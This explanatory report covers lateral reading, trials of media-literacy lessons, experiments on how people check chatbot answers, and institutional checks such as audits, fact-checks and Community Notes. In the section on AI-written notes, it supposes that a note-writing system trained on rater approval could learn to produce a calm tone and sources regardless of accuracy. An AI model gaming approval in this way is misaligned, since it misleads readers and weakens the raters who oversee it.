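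One fact-checker was evaluating an article on minimumwage.com that argued higher wages would raise food prices and leave Americans with fewer jobs. She looked at it for six seconds, then opened the site's "About" page, which listed the Employment Policies Institute as its parent. The institute's own site described it only as a non-profit research organisation, so after about half a minute she opened a new tab and searched for its name.

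She read the extracts under the links, skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a site about lobbying and public relations. According to the entry, a public relations firm had created the institute as one of several front groups, and a *New York Times* reporter who went there had seen no evidence of an institute office. To confirm this, she followed a link to a radio report and searched its text for the institute's name. She returned to the article only after this check, which took a little over two minutes.

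She had to leave the site because organisations rarely publish the most damaging facts about themselves. In Education Week (2023), Wineburg gives the example of ILSI, a group that food companies have supported. Its website didn't mention that Mars, which makes M&M's, had left because it didn't want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies".

But leaving a site isn't enough to check it. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com by searching for "minimum wage.com", with a space. She got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative?", got another page of results from the same organisation, and gave up.

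The fact-checker found out who was behind the article but not whether it was right about wages, and a lobbying firm can publish accurate figures. Wineburg and McGrew scored people mainly on whether they identified the organisation, and they chose sites that look more neutral than they are, which suits lateral reading. Lateral reading would help the woman spot a supplement seller posing as a clinic, but it would help less with two honest health pages if one of them doesn't mention lisinopril.

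The fact-checkers also knew a great deal about news outlets and search engines before they started. The comparison therefore shows that experts use lateral reading, but not that other people would do as well after a few lessons.

### What happened in classrooms

Wineburg's team turned the fact-checkers' methods into six one-hour lessons, which teachers in an American school district taught over three months. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) compared students who took the lessons with students who did not, and those who took them became significantly better at judging online sources. About 460 students took part, according to an early report in Education Week (2020), but the researchers randomly assigned six whole schools rather than individual students. With only three schools in each group, something peculiar to one school could have affected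 the result.

A trial in an American college civics course gives a clearer picture of what students did. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compared 136 students who had six class sessions on checking sources with 94 who took the usual course. About two weeks after the last session, the students judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasoning. The table shows how many read laterally and also reached the right verdict:

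| Type of problem | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or medical claim | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Claim from an interest group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

These are large gains, but on each problem, most of the taught students still didn't complete both steps. The figures also understate how well the untaught students judged what they read. One problem used a clinic's page promoting baking soda as a cancer treatment, and students who rejected it without searching weren't counted as successful.

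Students could know about the media and still fail to check what they read. Before the course, they scored 74 percent on a test of general media knowledge, but only 7 percent of them read laterally and reached the right verdict on even one of the four problems.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources, with 17,120 participants. The lessons raised scores by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, the average person who took the lessons did better than about 66 percent of those who didn't. Lateral reading had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations, but this figure comes from only 14 studies, and its lead over the other methods would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

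The lessons improved how people searched (an effect of 0.51) and what they knew about sources (0.52) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29). Results also varied so much that, on Fendt and colleagues' estimates, roughly one effect in eight would be below zero.

One check by Fendt and colleagues suggests that journals' preference for positive results has substantially distorted the average effect they report. About 51 percent of the results were statistically significant, but their statistical model implied that only 16 percent would be if researchers had published everything. Another of their methods lowers the average from 0.42 to 0.36. They still think a large distortion is unlikely.

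### Do the lessons last?

Two recent trials followed people up to see whether the effects shrink with time, which Fendt and colleagues did not test. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults, chosen to represent the country. Some learned to judge news outlets by lateral reading, and others learned to search for evidence about a particular claim. Both lessons improved discernment slightly, although some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, neither group was distinguishable from people who had not had a lesson.

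Discernment had risen in every group, including the untaught one, so the taught groups may not have forgotten anything. Taking the first test may have made everyone more careful, or the later questions may have been easier.

*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg, 2025) tested a fact-checking workshop of about half an hour, followed by a class discussion, in a Swedish school. Earlier research had found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations within days of the same workshop. Three months after the workshop in this study, Nygren and colleagues found no significant effect on how students rated a true Facebook post and a false one.

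After the ratings, the researchers also asked students whether they had used Google, reverse image search or any other aid, which is a reasonable test of whether people check without being told to. The share who said they had rose from 12 percent before the workshop to 13 percent after it among students who attended, and from 14 to 15 percent among those who did not. Both posts contained text and pictures that students could have looked up, but most judged the posts without doing so.

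The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It compared 260 students at one school, used only two posts, and did not fully control which classes had the workshop. Longer teaching may work better. In Fendt and colleagues' analysis, the effect of lateral reading lessons grew by about 0.10 for every extra 100 minutes. A half-hour workshop is a weak test of what a school could do over several years, but it is close to the amount of teaching many people are likely to get.

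### Deciding what not to read

Lateral reading is also relevant to information overload because it partly involves reading less. In the lawsuit task, one fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds looking over her search results and skipped the top three, which all came from the organisation behind the lawsuit. On Wikipedia, she used the table of contents to jump to the section she needed.

Kozyreva, Wineburg, Lewandowsky and Hertwig named the broader skill *critical ignoring* in a 2023 article. They argue that people need to learn what to ignore as well as how to evaluate what they read. They recommend lateral reading for unfamiliar sites, not responding to people who post to provoke, and "self-nudging", which means removing distractions from one's surroundings, for instance by turning off notifications. Self-nudging uses the same methods as ordinary nudging, but the person chooses the nudge.

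With critical ignoring, a quick check could save people from reading worthless pages that look like good ones.

Whether checking pages is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes. Suppose three of the woman's ten pages are sound, and each page takes four minutes to read. In her 20 minutes she can read five pages chosen at random, of which 1.5 will be sound on average. If she can check a page in half a minute, she can check all ten in five minutes, read the three sound ones in 12, and have three minutes left. If each check takes two minutes, checking all ten will take the full 20 minutes and leave no time to read any of them.

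A full check is likely to take longer than half a minute. The fact-checkers needed an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds to trace minimumwage.com to the public relations firm. The 40 percent of students who managed it needed about seven minutes, even with a prompt to find out who was behind the site. So people are right when they say they don't have time to check everything. The woman would do better to look down the results for an organisation she knows, open that page first, and save a full check for an unfamiliar page she is about to act on.

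*Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends simple routines that can become as automatic as washing one's hands. Such habits would also help people like the students in the Swedish trial, most of whom never started to check. But researchers don't know how much critical ignoring relieves overload. Fendt and colleagues combined results on search behaviour, reasoning, knowledge of sources and credibility judgements, not on whether people read less or made better decisions afterwards.

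### Better judgement or more doubt?

Another objection is that lessons about misinformation may only make people suspicious. This would be a poor result, since Pfänder and Altay found that people already doubt true news slightly more than they believe false news.

In the German trial, learning lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources on average, while learning to search for evidence raised trust in trustworthy ones. The researchers found no sign that either lesson backfired. The Swedish trial found no clear effect, and the closest it came was that students who took the workshop rated the true post higher.

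Other kinds of lesson could carry more risk. *Inoculation* shows people weakened examples of manipulative tricks so that they will recognise the tricks later. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and concluded that inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more doubtful in general. Researchers still dispute this. Whether the games improve judgement or just make people more doubtful may matter less in the long run, since the Swedish students who played one of them, *Bad News*, showed no significant benefit after three months.

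Lateral reading has an advantage here in principle, because looking up a source can also show that it is reliable. One of the problems given to college students was a surprising but true story about a school district that had armed its students with rocks. A student who had learned only to distrust surprising stories would reject it, but a search would show that established news organisations had reported it.

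### AI literacy

Schools are now extending these lessons to AI. In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, with a final version planned for 2026. It lists 22 competences under the headings of engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. One competence is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces.

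The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. Students will work in a simulated online environment that includes search, social media and AI tools. This should reveal more about their skills than asking them to rate themselves. But the results alone will not show which lessons work, because countries differ in much more than their teaching.

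In 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested whether teaching high school students about ChatGPT helps them catch its wrong answers. The students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Overall, students accepted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

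The text barely changed overreliance and increased underreliance. Researchers would have missed this harm if they had counted only the wrong suggestions that students accepted. Longer courses might work better than a single text.

Many studies of AI literacy don't count errors. *GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce* (Guo, 2026) surveyed 401 Chinese students about using AI to shop online. Students who rated their AI skills more highly also reported feeling less overloaded (a correlation of −0.42) and rated their decisions more highly (0.41). These correlations between self-ratings don't establish that AI literacy protects shoppers from overload or helps them choose well.

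However, the students rated their own skill, overload and decisions in a single questionnaire. They said whether they agreed, for example, that AI helped them make "highly systematic decisions", and nobody checked what they bought. Guo did not require them to have used AI for a real purchase. A student who is confident about everything would score well on all three measures, whether or not she could spot a false claim about a phone's battery. Guo acknowledges that the survey can't establish cause and effect, and cites research in which people performed better with AI but misjudged how well they had done.

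A more convincing trial would give taught and untaught people the same mix of right and wrong machine answers, without telling them to check. It would count how often each group accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, then repeat the test some months later.

### When the other sources are summaries too

Lateral reading was easier to teach when searches led mainly to pages written by people. Someone who looks up the Employment Policies Institute today may first see a machine-generated answer. If that answer draws on the institute's own "About" page, she seems to have consulted another source but has learned no more than she would have by staying on the site. In Goldman's terms, the answer is a copy and adds no independent support.

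She can get round this by opening the pages the summary cites and checking who runs them. That takes longer than reading the summary, but it uses the same skill the fact-checkers used.

Checking a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen is harder, because the method depends on a source having a reputation. A fact-checker who discovers that a lobbying firm runs a site learns something about every article on it. Someone who finds out which company built a chatbot learns much less about a particular answer, since the same chatbot can give a sound warning about kidneys in one sentence and a wrong dose in the next.

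The woman therefore has to check the claim as well as the source, which is closer to the second lesson in the German trial. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, pasting a headline into a search engine often brought up unreliable sites. Similarly, if she pastes in the sentence from the machine's answer, she may find pages that repeat it. She would do better to search for the names of the two drugs and open a health service's page about lisinopril, which should list the painkillers to avoid.

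## Which tools help people check machine answers?

Opening a health service's page takes the woman a few of her twenty minutes. Whether this is time well spent depends on how often machine answers are wrong, how likely she is to notice an error, and what the error would cost her. If an answer is wrong with probability e, a check catches the error with probability d, and acting on the error costs L, the check is worth up to

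e × d × L.

If one answer in ten is wrong, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and each error costs £50, the check is worth an average of £4 per answer. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, it is worth 40 pence. These figures are upper limits because a check can also lead someone to reject a right answer.

A tool can help by making checks cheaper or by making them catch more errors. But the formula also means that people have less reason to check as AI systems improve. Suppose each check takes £1 worth of someone's time, so that checking pays only if more than 2.5 percent of answers are wrong:

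| Answers that are wrong | Is a check worth £1? | Errors acted on per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 20 |
| 2.4% | No | 24 |
| 1% | No | 10 |

Someone who moves from the worst of these systems to one with a quarter as many errors will act on slightly more errors, because they stop checking and catch none of those that remain. They are still better off, since they save £1,000 worth of checking and lose only £200 more to errors. But if a mistake about her kidneys would be as bad for the woman as losing £5,000, a check is worth £40 to her even when only 1 percent of answers are wrong.

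Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked Americans in 2025 whether they checked what AI systems told them. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they did at least sometimes. Some had stopped as they came to trust the system, and one explained that they used AI "to be quick and that's an extra step". About 11 percent said they checked when something looked wrong, which won't catch a plausible error. Kelley and colleagues note that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become rarer or subtler, but they don't predict how. Most experiments on checking tools can't test this, because 30 to 50 percent of the answers in them are wrong.

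### Passages, explanations and the full text

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check AI answers. They had 162 Americans judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering details such as where the research took place and what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong; one, for example, placed a Scottish study in Alberta.

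One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw only an explanation written by an AI model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
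| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates, which follow from the two rows above them if exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

The passages saved time, and people who used them were about as accurate as people with the full article. The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups could be due to chance. But the explanations made people miss far more errors. The overall accuracy of people who saw explanations was similar to that of the other groups only because they accepted nearly all of the right answers, which were the majority. They also rated their trust in the AI system that had produced the answers higher, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article.

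The explanations led people to reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones, while the passages, if anything, did the opposite. Which is better depends on how common errors are. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs £50, and rejecting a right one wastes £5 on finding another. If one answer in ten is wrong, a check is worth about £3.30 with the full article or the passages and £1.90 with an explanation, not counting the time it takes. If one in a hundred is wrong, a check with an explanation is still worth 10 pence, but a check with the article loses 8 pence and one with the passages loses 39 pence, because rejecting right answers costs more than catching wrong ones saves. This assumes people would judge answers the same way if errors were rarer, which nobody has tested.

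The study did not test the explanations fairly. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore expected an independent check but mostly read defences of the answer, although the model sometimes produced arguments against wrong answers anyway. A model that gave arguments both for and against an answer might mislead people less.

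Telling models to defend claims is probably only part of the problem, though. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked models to assess claims instead, and the study's 80 participants still relied too much on wrong explanations.

Passages may instead fail to reveal what an answer leaves out, because Irons and colleagues selected them by matching words in the answer. If the woman learns from a machine answer only that ibuprofen relieves back pain, the closest passages will be about back pain, and the kidney warning may be three paragraphs further on. Passages and explanations were as good as the full article for short facts such as a location. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with explanations, and possibly more accurate than with passages.

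### Links and evidence beside the answer

Most machine answers come with links, which can make people trust an answer more even when the links are worthless. But links to good sources also seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI assistant answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the assistant:

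| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Assistant wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without either aid, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points without reducing agreement with right ones, so they did not simply make people more doubtful. But when a wrong answer had both links and an explanation, people agreed with it almost as much as when it had neither.

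Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who saw links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so clicking may not explain the difference. Most of those who clicked still answered incorrectly, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

Contradictions within an answer gave people another way to spot errors. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, 70 percent of people still agreed with the answer, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and those three may simply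 have been easier.

People look at evidence much more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents that opened in the same window. For every claim, 64 percent of them opened both documents. In earlier experiments with links to outside pages, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked.

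Explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted wrong verdicts, which was 36 percent of the time overall. This differs from what Irons and colleagues found, probably because participants in this study could read the evidence as well as the explanation. An explanation may do most harm when it replaces the source. Explanations still discouraged some reading, since 55 to 57 percent of people who had one opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83 percent of those without one. The task also encouraged caution, because instead of accepting a verdict, participants could choose "do more research", which took no further work.

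### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to make people less quick to accept an answer. In their study, 400 people answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures. Each person gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Half of the advice was bad.

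One group saw a disclaimer that reminded them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. Another saw highlighting on the words the model had been least certain about when it wrote them. A third got advice that left out the final answer, so they had to work it out from the reasoning. These are the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice:

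| | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and hidden answers made people reject more bad advice. People also seemed to follow less good advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it did not do so for the estimates. For those, hiding the answer clearly increased underreliance. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 percent, while the share who ignored bad advice rose from 15 to 43 percent.

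A disclaimer may not be enough. Each person answered only a few questions, and people who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it, as clinicians do with some of their alerts. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70 percent of people already said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and people preferred advice to check the results over a reminder that AI can be wrong.

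Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had to answer before seeing the advice. Designers use such steps, called *cognitive forcing*, to reduce overreliance. People who got plain advice still followed 56 percent of the bad advice on the logic questions, so answering first is a weak safeguard when the questions are hard. The experiment couldn't measure how much answering first helped, because nobody saw the advice first.

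Warnings that identify where a system tends to fail are more promising. According to Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. The formula shows how such warnings can make checking worthwhile when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong and each check costs £1. Without a warning, a check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × £50 = 40 pence, so no answer is worth checking. Now suppose a warning marks 200 answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones. A check on a marked answer is then worth 0.04 × 0.8 × £50 = £1.60, compared with 10 pence for an unmarked one. It makes sense to check only the marked answers, which will catch six or seven of the ten errors.

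### Confidence scores

A confidence score could do the same for individual answers, if it were reliable and people understood it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they read such scores in conflicting ways. Some took 85 percent confidence to mean an 85 percent chance that the answer was right, while others thought 85 percent of the answer was right or that it matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who thinks this will check less because of the score.

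The same team showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, another blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right, and some were dangerously wrong, such as a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. People who saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Average ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by about 0.15 points. The confidence labels therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, but neither had much effect. The experiment did not measure whether people would rely on the answers, and participants had no way to look anything up.

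People also follow certainty scores that are unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, the AI system was right half of the time whether its stated certainty was high or low, but people accepted 63 percent of its high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the others. Following such a score can change which errors people make, but not reduce how many they make. Scores that reflect a model's actual confidence may be more informative. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's wording matched its actual confidence. Wording alone can also have an effect. Irons and colleagues cite research in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered trust and made people more accurate.

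### Asking another AI system

Instead of judging a chatbot's answer themselves, people can ask a second chatbot and compare the answers. According to *When Should I Trust This?*, a 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users found that this was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

A second system is a better check when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only 1.2 percent of the time. If they share half of their errors, perhaps because they rely on the same web pages, it is wrong 5.6 percent of the time. If they share all of them, their agreement adds nothing, as with the writers in Goldman's example who copied one another.

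Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then send it follow-up prompts, such as telling it that it was wrong and should try again. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 helped 2,159 Americans tell true headlines from false ones, using 40 political headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help, whereas fact-checks written by people improved discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT correctly called 90 percent of the false headlines false, but it called only 15 percent of the true ones true. It was unsure about most of the rest and called 20 percent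 of the true headlines false. Belief in the true headlines that it called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the false headlines that it was unsure about rose by nine. AI fact-checkers have since improved a great deal.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used a much better checker, built on GPT-5.1 with web search. They gave it a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, which were right about 80 to 91 percent of the time. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the chatbot, and rated them again. The chatbot's politics made little difference, but its verdict mattered whether it was right or wrong:

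| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust, true headlines | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| Change in trust, false headlines | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

(The two figures in each cell come from the two experiments.)

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. A checker that is right nine times out of ten and wrong otherwise would still help on balance. The figures from the first experiment imply that it would raise trust in true headlines by about 0.74 points and lower trust in false ones by 0.66. An "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, but it also lowered trust in true ones in the first.

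The chatbot had an advantage that the woman may not have, because people had often already checked the claims it was given. The false headlines in the study by He and colleagues came from fact-checking websites, and the researchers told the chatbot to consult such sites where possible. A new claim that no one had checked would be a harder test.

People most need a second AI system's help when the first one's answer is wrong. But Yazan and colleagues found that when their chatbot's answer was wrong, people who had visited more pages from other AI systems were not significantly more likely to get the question right. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

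The woman could use a second system more safely by having it find evidence instead of giving a verdict. She could ask it to search a health service's page on lisinopril and quote every sentence about painkillers. She can then confirm in a few seconds that the sentences are on the page and read whether they mention ibuprofen. If the system finds nothing, she still doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe and should ask the pharmacist.

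## What institutions can do when individuals cannot check

The pharmacist can answer the woman's question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril because researchers ran trials, a regulator reviewed them, and a reference book's editors turned the results into a warning she can find in seconds. She has never tested the combination herself. Most people rely on institutions like these for nearly everything they believe about medicine, law and distant events, and could not test most of it themselves.

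One careful check can serve everyone who has the same question. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers took almost three and a half minutes to trace minimumwage.com to a public relations firm. If a million readers each did the same, they would spend about 57,000 hours in total. A professional could spend a whole day on the site and publish the answer for all of them.

Institutions that check claims for readers can also be wrong, so somebody has to check them too. Suppose a million people each look into a claim for themselves, and each has a 20 percent chance of getting it wrong. About 200,000 will be wrong about any given claim. If they all rely on one institution that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the average number who are wrong falls to 50,000 per claim. But on one claim in 20, the whole million will be wrong, and nobody will have reached a different answer that might expose the mistake.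 Governments and advertisers can also put pressure on one institution more easily than on a million readers. Several institutions that work independently and publish their evidence would reduce this risk, but readers would then have to choose between them when they disagree, which is Goldman's problem of the two experts again.

### Auditing the answers

Auditors can measure an error rate that individual users can't detect. If 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, someone who checks 20 answers has a 36 percent chance of finding no mistakes. An auditor who checks 2,000 will usually get within a percentage point of the true rate.

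Companies sometimes act on published failures. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025, after the BBC complained that one had falsely reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. A year later, Google removed AI Overviews from some searches about liver blood tests, after the *Guardian* reported that they could mislead patients about what counts as a normal result. Both companies dealt with the failure that had been reported, but wider improvements are harder to credit to audits. The assistants did better in the BBC's second audit than in its first, but their makers had released better models in the meantime and might have done so without the first audit.

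A company can tune its system to the auditor's questions, and an average score doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Nobody appears to have tested whether reading an audit helps people judge individual answers.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The auditors will check whether OpenAI meets its legal duties, so they may never publish an error rate for ChatGPT's answers.

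The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT to search. It isn't settled whether the duties also cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Researchers can already request data from Google. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

### Ratings and fact-checks

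Companies like NewsGuard employ journalists to score news sites on criteria such as whether they correct errors and disclose their owners. A browser extension can show the score beside each link, so readers can see a site's track record without having to research it themselves.

In 2022, Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported an experiment in which some Americans installed NewsGuard's browser extension, which labels news sites by reliability. On average, it did not measurably improve the quality of the news they read or reduce their false beliefs. The heaviest readers of unreliable news seemed to move to better sources, but most people rarely visit unreliable sites, so the labels could not have changed much for them. A rating for a whole chatbot would also be a poor guide to any one of its answers.

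Fact-checks of individual claims have better evidence behind them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and reported in 2021 that the fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

Fact-checkers' warning labels reduce belief in false headlines even among the many people who distrust fact-checkers. Cameron Martel and David Rand found that the labels reduced belief by about 28 percent on average, and by about 13 percent among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. The bigger problem is that fact-checkers can't keep up with the supply of claims. Other experiments have found that when some false stories carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones slightly more believable.

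Fact-checkers also depend on whoever pays them. Meta funded American organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, but in 2025 it ended the programme and began replacing it with notes written by users.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Meta copied the idea from Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) began piloting in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, under posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

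An algorithm works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings. In simplified form, it assumes that

rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

It then looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. Nobody tells it which raters are on the left or right, but on X the viewpoint it finds corresponds closely to politics. A note appears if its helpfulness passes a threshold. If ratings split along political lines, the algorithm attributes them to slant, which doesn't count towards the threshold. For example, suppose 80 percent of the people who rate two notes lean left:

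| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Overall approval | Approval with each side counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note A would win a vote, but note B has the better chance of appearing.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs Community Notes, summarises outside research on the system's effects. Allen and colleagues found that 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 percent once a note was attached.

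A note can only affect what happens after it appears. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and the note appears after the first 800. If the note cuts the remaining 200 by 46 percent, the post still gets 908 reposts, a reduction of about 9 percent.

In a 2024 experiment by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues, people trusted notes that explained what was wrong with a post more than they trusted plain warning flags, and the notes also helped them identify misleading posts. This is more direct evidence of better judgment than a drop in reposts, which doesn't necessarily mean that readers judge better.

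The main objection is that agreement between opponents isn't the same as truth. An accurate note will never appear if one side dislikes it enough. Miller and colleagues also cite a comparison by Zhao and Naaman, who found that community notes were faster than professional fact-checks but tended to build on them for common topics. If platforms replace fact-checkers with notes, the notes may get worse.

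### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. A year later, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 percent. In June 2026, an AI system built by X's parent company on its own Grok models wrote 52 percent of the notes shown. Of the posts with a note, 42 percent had only AI-written notes.

The company trained this AI writer on what raters had found helpful before, and added filters that predict whether raters will approve a draft. If raters judge a note partly by its calm tone and its list of sources, a system trained to win their approval can learn to supply both, whether or not the note is right. Their approval would then be weaker evidence of accuracy. Miller and colleagues report how often raters approved the AI notes, but not how often the notes were accurate. But the scoring algorithm and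 its data are public, so outsiders can test the notes' accuracy.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same posts. Centrist raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Raters on the left and right also preferred the AI notes, but the margin was smaller on the right. Only 13 percent of the AI notes reached the public, however, compared with 18 percent of the human ones.

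The AI notes may have done worse because they were late. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, and the scoring algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters also thought the AI notes were more neutral and cited better sources, but these ratings measure approval rather than accuracy.

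Combining people and AI has so far worked poorly. X also has collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and revises in response to people's comments. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), only 1.8 percent of these became public, compared with 14.1 percent of AI notes and 9.0 percent of human ones. Most collaborative notes had too few raters to appear, since a note in effect needs about ten and the typical collaborative note had five.

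### Records of where content came from

Companies can attach a record of how content was made instead of judging whether it is true. A camera or an AI image generator can record the time and the tool used in a file, then sign the file with a secret key. If anyone later changes the file, the signature no longer matches.

A valid digital signature in a file's provenance record proves that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A signed photograph can still show a staged scene or have an inaccurate caption. A missing record proves nothing, because a screenshot of the file doesn't preserve it.

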